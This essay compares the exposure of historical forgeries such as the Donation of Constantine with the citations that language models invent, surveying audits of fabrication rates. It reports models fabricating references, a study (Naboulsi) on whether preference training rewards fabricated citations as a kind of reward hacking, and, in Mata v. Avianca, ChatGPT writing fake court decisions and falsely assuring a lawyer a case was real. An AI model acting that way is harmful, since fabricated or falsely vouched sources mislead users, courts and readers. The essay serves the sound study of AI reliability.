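# Historical forgery detection and AI-fabricated sources: what carries over from the Donation of Constantine

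## The Donation of Constantine and the citations that language models invent

The Donation of Constantine is a forged decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine the Great, who died in 337, gives the popes authority over Rome and the western half of his empire. Someone, probably at the papal court, wrote it in the eighth century, more than four hundred years after the events it describes. Popes and lawyers relied on it during the Middle Ages. Scholars exposed it in the fifteenth century, chiefly by reading it closely and comparing it with other records, methods historians still learn.

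Chatbots built on language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, have been publicly available since late 2022. They sometimes cite books, articles and court cases that do not exist. Researchers have copied these references into papers, and lawyers have copied them into court filings. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 about five such legal cases were turning up every day. A judge or editor who doubts one of these references has a problem that a fifteenth-century scholar would recognise, because the text looks right but what it refers to may not exist.

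In this section, a *forgery* is a document made to pass as the work of another person, office or time. A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a work, case or passage that does not exist, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A *corrupted citation* refers to a real work but has errors in details such as the author, year or page. *Philology* is the study of texts through the history of their words, grammar and transmission.

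### What the Donation granted, and who used it

In the text, Constantine says that Pope Sylvester I baptised him and cured him of leprosy. In return, he makes the pope supreme over the four other patriarchs, gives him the Lateran palace and the imperial crown, and raises the Roman clergy to the highest ranks of Roman society. Camporeale, in *Lorenzo Valla’s Oratio on the Pseudo-Donation of Constantine*, considers the most significant passage to be the one that hands over Rome and "all the provinces, places and cities of Italy and the western regions". Constantine then announces that he will move to Byzantium, so that no earthly emperor interferes with the Church.

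Christopher Coleman edited and translated the best-known attack on the decree as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). He thought the decree was most likely forged in the papal chancery, and most likely during the reign of Paul I (757–767). The popes of those years were breaking with the emperor in Constantinople. On Coleman's reading, they already held much of what the Donation gives them, and the forger provided the documentation for it.

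The decree circulated inside other books. The Pseudo-Isidorian Decretals, a large and widely read collection of church law produced in the Frankish lands in about 850, included it along with more than ninety forged papal letters. Parts of the decree later appeared in most medieval collections of canon law, including Gratian's *Decretum* of about 1140. There it has the heading *Palea*, a label for later additions, and its early critics held that Gratian's pupil Paucapalea had added it. From then on, anyone invoking Constantine's gift could cite a respected lawbook by section and chapter.

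Leo IX quoted a long stretch of the Donation to the patriarch of Constantinople in 1054, and Coleman counted at least ten popes who cited it. But intense debate over it began only in the twelfth century, according to Renna's *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40* (2014). By Renna's account, Innocent IV, in the thirteenth century, was the first pope to claim full power explicitly on its basis, and even he treated it as confirming an authority he already had from Christ and Peter. Opponents of the papacy mostly disputed the gift's validity rather than the document's authenticity, arguing that an emperor had no right to give his empire away. EBSCO's reference article mentions only one accusation of forgery before the fifteenth century, made by the emperor Otto III in 1001.

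### Two critics with interests of their own

The German churchman and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa made the first serious attempt to prove the decree false, in *De concordantia catholica* (1433). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Cusa, he wrote it at the Council of Basel, which was in dispute with the pope, and the book defends the council's authority over the pope's. Lorenzo Valla, an Italian humanist and expert in Latin, followed with his own treatise seven years later. Coleman judged that Cusa had covered part of the ground better, but that Valla's treatise was fuller and better written, and was the one that settled the matter for the world at large.

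The part of Valla's book that lasted is its close work on words and facts, but the book as a whole is an odd start for a scholarly method. Ginzburg (2000), in *Lorenzo Valla sulla donazione di Costantino*, divides it in two. In one half, Valla invents conversations between Constantine, his sons and the pope to show that no emperor would have made such a gift. In the other, he shows that the document is forged by pointing to things, names and usages that did not exist at its claimed date. Traninger's *Performing Dissent*, a project for a new edition, treats the whole book as a rhetorical performance, and Renna finds it at times a rambling collage.

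Valla was also secretary to Alfonso V of Aragon, who was fighting for the kingdom of Naples and took the city in 1442. Pope Eugenius IV claimed the right to decide who ruled there, and according to Camporeale that claim rested on the Donation. In a letter of 1443, Valla denied acting from hatred of the pope. He said he had written for truth and religion, and for some renown, "to show that I alone knew what no one else knew". That boast was false if Renna is right that Valla had already read Cusa.

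Renna thinks it too simple to call Valla a publicist for his employer, and argues that Valla hoped to draw the new German king, Frederick III, into Italian affairs. The evidence for this is thin, since the treatise never mentions Frederick and Renna has to imagine much of Valla's reasoning. Other modern scholars doubt that anyone took the Donation very seriously by 1440. Valla's motives do not determine whether the decree is genuine, and a reader who distrusted him could check the same words in the same lawbook. Agreement that the Donation was forged still came slowly. Ulrich von Hutten printed the treatise in 1517 and Protestant reformers took it up, but agreement became nearly universal only with Caesar Baronius's church history, published from 1588.

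### A forged title that readers took for history

Pseudohistory usually means an account of the past that looks like scholarship but evades its tests. Lee (2025), in *Forgeries, Fakes, and Phantom Time*, gives the examples of Jean Hardouin, who believed that most texts from before 1300 were forgeries, and Anatoly Fomenko, who argues that early modern scholars invented everything before the year 1000. The Donation is pseudohistory in a narrower sense. Its maker produced a document to prove legal ownership, not a theory of the past, and later readers took the story in it as a record of events.

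Hardouin and Fomenko made the opposite mistake and saw forgery nearly everywhere. Flagging a genuine item as fabricated is a *false alarm*, and a check that catches every fake is of little use if it also flags half of the genuine items.

### How a model produces a reference to nothing

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a passage of text and estimates what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the text that actually follows each passage. The model writes by repeating this estimate, adding one word or fragment each time.

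A model trained on a great many references gets their format right almost every time, because they nearly all list surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages. But it predicts these details without checking a catalogue. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) links the errors to how often a paper appears in the training text. A famous paper appears so often that the model can reproduce its details nearly word for word. The model retains little about a rarely cited paper and fills the gaps with plausible details. Later training can make these errors worse when it rewards a confident answer over "I don't know".

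Niimi gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One of its answers can be broken down as follows.

| Part of the reference | What the model produced | Apparent origin, according to Niimi |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | Chitturi and Raghunathan appear on a genuine study |
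| Start of the title | "RFM and CLV" | A different genuine paper |
| Rest of the title | "Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | Invented |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Numerical details | 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10 | Invented |

No such paper exists, but a marketing scholar might not notice, because several parts of the citation would be correct in other citations. Language models also invent archival documents. When the historian Guido Abbattista asked ChatGPT what Victor Hugo thought of the ethnographic displays at the Paris Exposition of 1867, it produced a letter from Hugo to Mary Weston Chapman. Abbattista (2025) found no verifiable basis for the letter.

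Niimi's model worked from its training alone. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes a stricter design in which the model outputs only an identifying number for a document the system has retrieved, and an ordinary program checks the number and fills in the reference from a database. This should keep out invented works, but the sentence before the reference can still misreport the document.

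Language models may invent references less often than they get the details of real ones wrong. Of the 100 references that Niimi collected, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which compared several models, classed only 6% of faulty citations as outright fabrications. Yet *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports an audit in which 66% of 100 faulty citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were total fabrications. The difference in samples probably explains much of the gap, because anyone looking for machine errors in published papers will notice a nonexistent work sooner than a wrong page number, which could be a human error.

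### Evidence and checks

*Internal evidence* lies within the text or citation itself, such as a word the supposed author could not have known or a volume number that does not fit the year. *External evidence* comes from other records, catalogues or witnesses. A historian testing the Donation can check whether anyone in the fourth century mentions the gift, and a reader testing a citation to a journal article can check the journal's table of contents. The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. For example, a historian can tell that a word is too late for its document only by knowing from other texts when people began to use it.

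There are also two kinds of citation check to distinguish. An *existence check* is a search for whether the cited work exists as described. A *support check* means reading the work to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for. The RFM reference fails the existence check at once. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a study of student dissertations in computing, ranks fabrications on three levels. At the top level, the paper is real and every detail of the citation is right, but the content does not support the claim. Such a citation passes an existence check, and catching it usually requires a person or program to read the full text.

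The Donation passes both checks. Suppose a church lawyer in 1300 cited Gratian for the claim that Constantine gave Italy to the pope. A suspicious colleague who looked up the chapter would find exactly what the lawyer said. The claim would still be false, because it rests on a forged decree. To discover that, the colleague would have to investigate whether the decree was authentic, using philology and *provenance*, the documented history of where an item came from and who held it. A typical invented citation is easier to expose because the document it cites doesn't exist. But a model can also write the missing document if someone asks for it, and then the two checks are no longer enough.

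The Donation and invented citations also differ in intent. Coleman traced the Donation to the papal court of the 750s and 760s partly by asking whose situation it fitted. With an invented reference, there may be no forger to find. Fortune notes that most of the affected papers in one survey had only one or two fabricated citations among several dozen, which suggests that their authors did not know the citations were fabricated.

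### Who has made the comparison before

Several historians and literary scholars have compared old forgeries with AI. In *Authentic Artifice?*, Rebecca Menmuir (2025), who edits scholarship on medieval literary forgeries, starts from the historian Anthony Grafton's view that forgers and critics are bound together, each improving the other. Now that publishers use software to look for machine-written text, Menmuir concludes that "both the forger and the critic have become AI". In *Searching for Authenticity*, Jackson (2025) discusses early modern England, where people feared that written documents could be forged and did not always trust them above memory. Jackson also sees a difference, because historians ask who made a source and why, and a chatbot's answer has no person behind it to ask about.

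Other writers have worried about AI-generated documents and pictures. Rômulo da Silva Ehalt asked in *The Spectre of AI-Generated Historical Documents* (2024) how long it would be before AI produced fully realistic historical documents. Evill-Pearce, in *Real Enough?*, made a fake photograph of a newly opened Egyptian tomb in under a minute, then found a sphinx with three front legs, coins that looked too late for the tomb, and candles already burning in a tomb that had supposedly just been opened. Donal O'Sullivan, a historian at California State University, Northridge, told CSUN's newsroom that forgery had been a "midwife" to historical expertise, though he was speaking of memes and online fakes.

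Computer scientists have also drawn on this history. *MedLatinEpi and MedLatinLit* (2020) introduced MedieValla, a program named after Valla that tests who wrote medieval Latin texts. It classified a disputed letter, traditionally attributed to Dante, as not his. *Stoicheia* (2026), which presents a model for filling gaps in ancient Greek texts, warns that a fluent guess can enter the scholarly record as if it rested on evidence. It adds, as reassurance, that philologists have dealt with forgeries since antiquity. That may be so, but their past experience may not carry over to the model's output, which is new.

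None of these writers tested the comparison by applying the historians' checks to machine fabrications and counting the results. The closest test is a small experiment by Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*. They trained a model only on texts from 1800 to 1875 and gave two literary scholars twenty unlabeled paragraphs, ten genuine and ten from the model. One scholar identified all ten machine-made paragraphs. The other mistook four of the ten for genuine, including one that seemed Victorian because it was "boring as hell".

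Both did badly on the genuine Victorian prose, where nine of their twenty verdicts were false alarms. The scholar who caught every fake had called at least fourteen of the twenty paragraphs machine-made, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The other rejected a passage of Dickens because of the phrase "brick-and-mortar", supposedly a coinage of the 1990s, although writers were using it in the nineteenth century. Two readers and twenty paragraphs cannot establish an error rate, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian did not intend them to. The Dickens verdict still shows that a sound historical method can fail when the person applying it has a date wrong.

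Larger studies cover only style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that readers could still tell a specially trained model's period prose from the real thing, but that even experts have trouble judging whether a passage suits its supposed date. For *Chronologic* (2026), researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, to separate genuine historical passages from models' imitations. It classified about 88% of unseen passages correctly. The researchers advise against relying on this figure, because further training could fairly easily make a model's imitations score better.

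It is still an open question which of the historians' checks work when a model produces the text, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. The Donation's forger gave himself away by writing eighth-century Latin, but a model trained on nothing later than 1875 has no later vocabulary to use. Readers can still check a citation against the journal, because a model that invents an article does not add it to the journal.

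## How forgers and language models make up sources

A check for fakes works only if making the fake left the trace that the check looks for. Comparing a suspect document with older books, for example, exposes a forger who copied from one of them, but not a forger who invented everything. The Donation, two other famous forgeries, and the references that language models invent all carry different traces.

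### A saint's life becomes an imperial decree

The forger of the Donation started from a popular legend. A Latin life of Pope Sylvester, in circulation by about 500, tells how Constantine persecuted Christians and fell ill with leprosy. Pagan priests advised him to bathe in the blood of infants, but he took pity on the mothers and refused. The apostles Peter and Paul then appeared to him in a dream and told him to send for Sylvester, who baptised and cured him. Over the following days, the grateful emperor issued a series of laws, including one that made the bishop of Rome head of all the priests in the empire.

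The forger rewrote this story in the first person, so that Constantine tells it as the reason for his gift, and expanded the law about priests into the Donation's long list of grants. The forger also added what readers expected of an official document, such as the emperor's titles at the top, threats against anyone who broke the decree, and a signature and date at the end.

The borrowed story repeats the legend's errors. Fourth-century writers report that a bishop named Eusebius baptized Constantine near Nicomedia, in modern Turkey, shortly before the emperor died. The forger had no old text to follow for most of the grants and filled them with the offices, clothes and Latin of the eighth century.

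### An ivory book in the sixth bookcase

The *Historia Augusta* is a collection of biographies of Roman emperors, their heirs and their rivals, covering most of the period from 117 to 285. It presents itself as the work of six authors writing around the year 300. In 1889 the German historian Hermann Dessau argued that a single person wrote all of it near the end of the fourth century. His evidence included passages taken from two short histories, by Aurelius Victor and Eutropius, which did not appear until the 360s. The historian Ronald Syme developed the case in *Ammianus and the Historia Augusta* (1968) and several later books, and portrayed the author as a learned hoaxer who enjoyed the deception. Most scholars now accept a single author and a late date, but disagree about the exact date and the work's purpose.

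This author invented nearly all of the collection's 150 or so letters, speeches, senate decrees and other documents. The collection also cites dozens of writers whom no other source mentions. One of them, a biographer called Cordus, appears more than twenty times, often as the authority for what an emperor ate or wore. The author complains that Cordus wastes time on trivia, which makes Cordus more believable, since few readers would expect a writer to invent an authority and then criticise him.

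The most elaborate reference is in chapter 8 of the life of Tacitus, who was emperor for some months in 275 and 276. After describing how the senate chose Tacitus, the author tells anyone who doubts it that the senate's decree, signed by Tacitus, is in an ivory book in the sixth bookcase of the Ulpian Library. The library was real and stood in Trajan's Forum in Rome, and the second-century writer Aulus Gellius mentions reading old magistrates' edicts there. But the ivory book appears in no other source, and historians regard both the book and the decree as inventions. The made-up bookcase number makes readers feel that somebody could go and look, much as a volume and page number does in a modern citation.

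The author may have expected some readers to see the joke. In the life of Aurelian, a city official offers him rare linen books from the same library, then tells him to write whatever he likes, because admired historians lied too.

The main lives up to Caracalla, who died in 217, contain a good deal of reliable information, because the author had good histories to draw on. He made up far more in the lives of minor figures and later emperors, where those histories ran out. Language models also invent most where they have least to draw on, though for a different reason.

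### The book behind the Protocols

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a forged record of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders supposedly planned to take over the world. A St Petersburg newspaper first printed it in 1903, and it spread widely after the Russian Revolution. In August 1921 Philip Graves, the Constantinople correspondent of *The Times*, showed that much of it came from an old French book that a Russian émigré had given him. The book had no title page but turned out to be Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell between Machiavelli and Montesquieu* (1864), a satire on the emperor Napoleon III that has nothing to do with a Jewish plot.

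Graves printed passages from the two books side by side. In Joly's satire, for instance, Machiavelli boasts that his press will have a hundred arms, like the god Vishnu, and the *Protocols* gives the same boast to the Elders. Norman Cohn, in *Warrant for Genocide* (1967), counted more than 160 borrowed passages, which make up about two-fifths of the *Protocols*. The passages follow Joly's order almost throughout, as if the forger had worked through the satire page by page and changed the speaker.

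Finding the text that the *Protocols* copied was enough to show that it was a fake, without dating its language or identifying its author. The Nazis and others still used it after that. A reference invented by a language model rarely has a single original. It combines fragments of many texts, and most of these fragments are too short and too common for anyone to trace.

### Recalling a famous paper and rebuilding an obscure one

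A language model can closely reproduce the details of a reference to a famous paper because, at each step, one continuation is far more probable than the rest.

When a model cites an obscure paper, many continuations of the reference are about equally probable, and the model picks one. Each choice affects the next. A wrong surname makes certain coauthors more likely, the topic of the request suggests a title, and the title suggests a journal. Nothing in this process corrects the reference to match the real paper. The parts fit together because the model chose each one to fit those before it.

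If this account is right, real references should come up again when someone repeats a request, while invented ones should change. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science and measured how often the same titles returned. On their scale, 0 means no title repeats, and values near 1 mean the model keeps giving the same few. Model averages reached 0.58 for real references but never exceeded 0.23 for invented ones. The titles that returned most often included famous papers such as "U-Net", on analysing medical images.

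The date of a paper matters too. Xu and colleagues found no real work matching 28% of the references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to collect mentions, and many appeared only after the developers had gathered the training text.

A model can also get part of a reference right and invent the rest. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. When an answer named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was correct in 97% of cases and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and invented coauthors. This is probably because writers usually refer to a paper by its first author and "et al.", so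 that name appears far more often in the training text than the others.

Poor recall explains why a reference is wrong, but not why the model gives one at all. Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the same models before and after this further training, using 900 questions. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the further training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 48 percentage points more in the further-trained versions than in the earlier ones. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

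One explanation is that the further training rewards answers that look well sourced, since raters seldom check. Naboulsi built a program that scored answers only on the surface features of their citations. The further-trained models' answers scored higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi also predicted that the training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, which did not happen. The models may simply have followed the request for citations. Naboulsi's conclusion about the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven".

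### A hundred fabricated citations, sorted

The NeurIPS audit mentioned earlier looked for fabricated references in published papers, whereas the experiments so far asked models for references directly. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 conference, and its staff confirmed 100 probable fabrications in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these fabrications by their most visible fault.

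| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", which the named journal never published |
| Partial corruption | 27 | A real paper on testing machine reasoning, with two authors missing, one wrongly added and the wrong conference |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A preprint number that leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors |
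| Placeholder | 2 | A reference whose author is "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible title under the name of a researcher who wrote similar articles |

The boundaries between these classes are unclear. Ansari defines total fabrication as having no overlap with any real work, including the place of publication, yet the avatar article names a real journal. A plausible title that belongs to no real work could also count as total fabrication. Ansari did all the sorting alone, so there is no measure of how far a second person would have agreed.

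Ansari also recorded a second fault for every citation. Identifier hijacking was the second fault in another 29 citations, so about a third of the sample carried an identifier that belonged to a different work. This can mislead a reader who clicks the link, sees a real paper and stops there, but anyone who compares the titles can easily spot the mismatch.

One of the 100, a reference to a nonexistent paper on estimating depth in images, had already appeared in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the false reference from its training text, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from the earlier paper. Models seem to repeat published fabrications only rarely. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used had been published with a fabricated reference, and when the models made one up for the same gap, it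 was nearly always different.

### What counts as an invention

Published fabrication rates range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers differ in how they label references they cannot match exactly. M. Z. Naser's audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, shows how much this labeling can change the measured rate.

Naser asked ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Half the requests were for recent work and half for classic work, and each model answered every request three times, producing 69,557 citations in total. A program searched three scholarly databases for each citation and scored the closest match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. Citations scoring 80 or more counted as real, and the rest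 as "hallucinated". By this measure, the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Naser then grouped the hallucinated citations by score. Those scoring 65 to 79, labeled "probable real", made up 58.3% of the total, and near misses, scoring 50 to 64, made up 31%. Another 4.7% only loosely resembled a real work, and the remaining 6% resembled none and counted as inventions.

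To test these labels, Naser had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 75 citations from the probable group. It found that 71 were genuine. More than half of the "hallucinated" citations therefore very likely refer to real works and are at worst corrupted. Counting the probable group as real lowers the models' hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8% and changes their ranking, moving Kimi K2.5 from sixth place to last.

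In a second sample of 75 citations that scored below 65, 8 were genuine. If both samples are representative, about 17% of all the citations were fabricated, compared with 42% under the original labels. This correction is rough because the samples were small and no person checked the model's verdicts.

The 6% figure for outright inventions, by contrast, is probably too low. A near miss may be a real title that the model garbled, or an invented title that shares common words with a real one. Most citations scoring below 65 are near misses, and GPT-4.1-mini could not confirm the great majority of its sample from this group. But it searched for exact titles and would have missed garbled ones too, so the audit cannot show how many near misses are inventions.

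The overall rate of 42% is well below the rates for both recent work (74.1%) and classic work (55.0%), so it must include something else, apparently an easier task in which models picked papers from a list they were given. The control group also doesn't support Naser's conclusion that models fabricate only when someone asks for citations. Its 3,030 answers contained none, but the models had been told not to cite anything, so the result shows only that they complied.

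Other studies also show that the number of fabricated citations depends on how they are labeled. *YouRA* (2026) reports that an automatic checker flagged 62 citations in machine-written papers as nonexistent, but human reviewers agreed on only 32. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labels references separately if its search could not settle whether they exist. In its basic test of Claude Sonnet, 38% of citations existed, 16% were fabricated and 46% were unresolved, so the true fabrication rate could be anywhere from 16% to 62%.

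### Rates for models working from memory

The next table gives the lowest and highest rates from three audits in which models worked mainly from memory. For Naser's audit, probable matches count as real.

| Audit | Field | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Four fields | GPT-5-mini, 9.3% | Kimi K2.5, 23.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Computer science | DeepSeek V3.1, 14.2% | Hunyuan A13B, 94.9% |
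| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine | Claude Opus 4.8, 10.2% | Ministral 3B, 98.4% |

Xu and colleagues had more reliable labels than Naser. People checked 400 of the references that the program had rejected and agreed with it on 392. But the instructions required an exact number of references and forbade an empty answer, so a model was not allowed to stop when it ran out of real papers. Models may invent fewer references in ordinary use than they did under these instructions.

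Topaz and colleagues let models decline, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52% of cases. This explains much of its low fabrication rate, because 21% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 declined far less often and identified a real paper, with a working identifier, in 78% of its answers. When a developer had models of several sizes in the test, the smallest identified the fewest real papers. The overall fabrication rate was 35% for the five models released in 2026, compared with 55% for all 26 models.

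The newest results come from *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked every section they cited against a collection of statutes. The best models almost never cited a nonexistent section, even from memory. That is an achievement, but real statutes are easier to guess than real journal articles. A country has a limited number of laws with numbered sections, so a wrong guess at a section number often matches one that exists. The test counts such a guess as real, even if the section is about something else.

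### What changes when the model searches

A model with web search can query a search engine, which returns pages or extracts for the model to read along with the question. The model can then copy the right title and authors from that text, which is much easier than recalling them from training. But in most systems it still writes the reference by predicting each fragment. It may also fail to search, find the wrong page, or mix what it found with what it recalls from training.

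Models are fairly reliable at copying references from records they are shown. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a set of records, and in the first round at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of them. Models invent more sources when they fail to search. In *NitiBench+*, all 13 proprietary models had fabrication rates at or near zero when they had a search tool, but some small models that rarely or never used the tool invented about a fifth of the sections they cited.

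Language models that can search still make mistakes in references, especially for recent papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gave three search-equipped models the title and first author of real papers and asked for the full reference. The models invented 1.8% of the individual details, but only half of the references were entirely correct. They got 93% of the details right for popular papers and 65% for recent ones. This suggests that models still rely on memory when they have search, although recent papers are also harder for a search engine to find.

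In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), Hell, Vovk and colleagues asked three mid-2025 AI systems with search tools to find literature for eight research projects. Of the 641 references, 3% were to papers that don't exist, and 64% were to real papers but got at least one detail wrong. OpenAI's Deep Research, which runs many searches before writing a report, gave 139 references, all to real papers.

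That 3% is probably too low. Hell and colleagues looked up each reference by its DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article. If the DOI led to any real paper, they classed the reference as real but wrongly described. In 54 cases, however, the title, first author, year and journal all differed from those of the paper they found. Some of these may be invented references with a real paper's DOI, like those in Ansari's sample. If all of them are, the fabrication rate is about 12%. A newer system, ChatGPT Pro 5.5, made no errors in 40 references in July 2026, but these were for only one of the eight projects.

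Research agents also cite web pages, and some invent links much more often than others. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. The archive misses some real pages, so this method can count real links as invented. By this measure, 13.3% of the links from Google's Gemini research agent were invented, compared with 3.5% of those from OpenAI's. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, the archive had no copy of any dead link, which suggests that those links did not come from the search results.

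These errors are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from as much as 16% to below 1% for all three. A smaller model used the same program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

### Purpose and distance in time

A forger usually has a motive. The maker of the *Protocols* wanted to turn people against Jews, and Coleman dated the Donation partly by asking whose situation it fitted. Asking the same question about a reference invented by a language model reveals little. The reference tends to support the user's argument because the user asked for support, but nobody chose its title or journal to deceive. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, the reward applies to citations in general and can't be detected in any one of them.

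The forger of the Donation was also writing about a world more than four centuries in the past, and the writer of the *Historia Augusta* pretended to have lived several generations earlier than he did. Both had to imagine what people of another time would have known and written, and both made mistakes that later readers could date. A model that invents a 2023 article doesn't have to reconstruct a distant period, because it was trained on many real articles from the same years and produces the names, topics and journals common in them.

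The sources a language model invents look more typical than the real literature does. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references, found that the nonexistent ones disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent. A well-known name on a plausible title gives a reader little reason for suspicion. The faults are more likely to be details that don't fit together or don't match outside records, such as an identifier that leads to a different paper.

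There is again a gap in time when someone asks a model for a historical document, such as the letter from Victor Hugo that Abbattista received. The model has to write as a person of 1867, but it was trained on a century and a half of later writing about Hugo and his world.

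## Opening the source that a citation names

The passage on Constantine's gift in Gratian's *Decretum* cites the Acts of Sylvester, the legend that the forger had rewritten. It adds that Pope Gelasius, who reigned in the 490s, had endorsed the book at a council of seventy bishops. A church lawyer who checked the *Decretum* would find the gift there, but Valla went on to check the Acts.

### Valla reads the Acts of Sylvester

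Valla started with Gelasius, whose words appear elsewhere in the *Decretum*, in a list of books that Christians may and may not read. According to the list, nobody knows who wrote the Acts of Sylvester, but many of the orthodox in Rome read them and other churches follow Rome's example. Valla accepted all of this. But the list doesn't mention a gift of Rome or the West, so Gelasius's words showed only that people read the Acts. Later scholars concluded that Gelasius did not write the list, but this doesn't affect Valla's argument.

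The Acts were easy to consult. Valla wrote that he had seen thousands of copies, surely an exaggeration, and that almost every cathedral read from them on Sylvester's feast day. Nobody had reported finding the gift there. He anticipated the objection that the lawbook might mean some other life of Sylvester. He answered that he knew of no other, and that the passage itself pointed to the one Gelasius had mentioned. He told his readers that they would make anyone who appealed to a record kept by the Greeks or the Hebrews "name his author, produce his book, and the passage", with a reliable translator to explain it. Yet they had not checked this book, which was well known and in their own language.

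The Acts do contain something close to the claim, a law that made the bishop of Rome head of all priests. The lawbook repeats that sentence correctly, then adds the crown, the palace and the western provinces as if the same law had granted them. A reader who found the first sentence in the Acts and stopped there would have thought the citation sound. Valla compared the forger to Sinon, the Greek in Virgil's *Aeneid* who wins the Trojans' trust with a few true statements before lying to them about the wooden horse.

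So the lawbook cites a real source that does not support its claim. Valla also saw that support from the Acts would have proved little. He considered them fiction and wrote that he would not have believed in the gift even if they had mentioned it.

### David Irving's footnotes

The same check can take years when an author has written many books from archives in another language. In 1996 the British writer David Irving sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel. In *Denying the Holocaust*, Lipstadt had described Irving as a Holocaust denier who distorted the evidence to suit his views. English law required the defendants to prove that this was true. They hired Richard Evans, a Cambridge historian of Germany, who spent about two years with two research assistants checking Irving's references against the documents. Evans's report was more than 700 pages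 long.

Checking whether the cited documents existed would have found little wrong, because Irving knew the archives well and most of the documents were real. Evans had to open the sources, as one reference in *Hitler's War* (1977) shows. Irving wrote that on 30 November 1941 Hitler summoned Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to his headquarters, and that Himmler then had to telephone an order that Jews were not to be liquidated. Irving's source was Himmler's handwritten telephone log, which is genuine and does record a call that afternoon to Himmler's subordinate Reinhard Heydrich. In English the entry is "Jew transport from Berlin. No liquidation."

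That entry concerns one trainload of about a thousand people, whom the SS had already shot outside Riga that morning. It does not mention Hitler, and Himmler's appointment diary puts his meeting with Hitler about an hour after the call. Irving had cited the entry as evidence that Hitler ordered the Jews in general to be spared.

The judge, Charles Gray, ruled for Lipstadt in April 2000 and found the criticisms of Irving's use of evidence almost always justified. He also found that Irving's errors consistently made Hitler look better, whereas honest mistakes should have gone in both directions. This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because its errors also lean one way, towards whatever the user wanted to support, without anyone meaning to deceive.

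Hardly anyone can spend two years checking another author's footnotes. Evans could because he was paid to do it for a lawsuit, and people have also most often opened the sources that language models cite during lawsuits.

### The judge asks for the cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers answered with a brief citing several helpful decisions that one of them had got from ChatGPT, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find the cases, and in April Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's side to file copies of the decisions.

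Valla made the same demand when he asked to see the book. In his time, a claimant who didn't have it would have needed skill and patience to forge it. Mata's lawyer went back to ChatGPT, which generated text for the missing decisions, and the lawyers filed it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it had answered that the case was real and that he could find it in the main legal databases.

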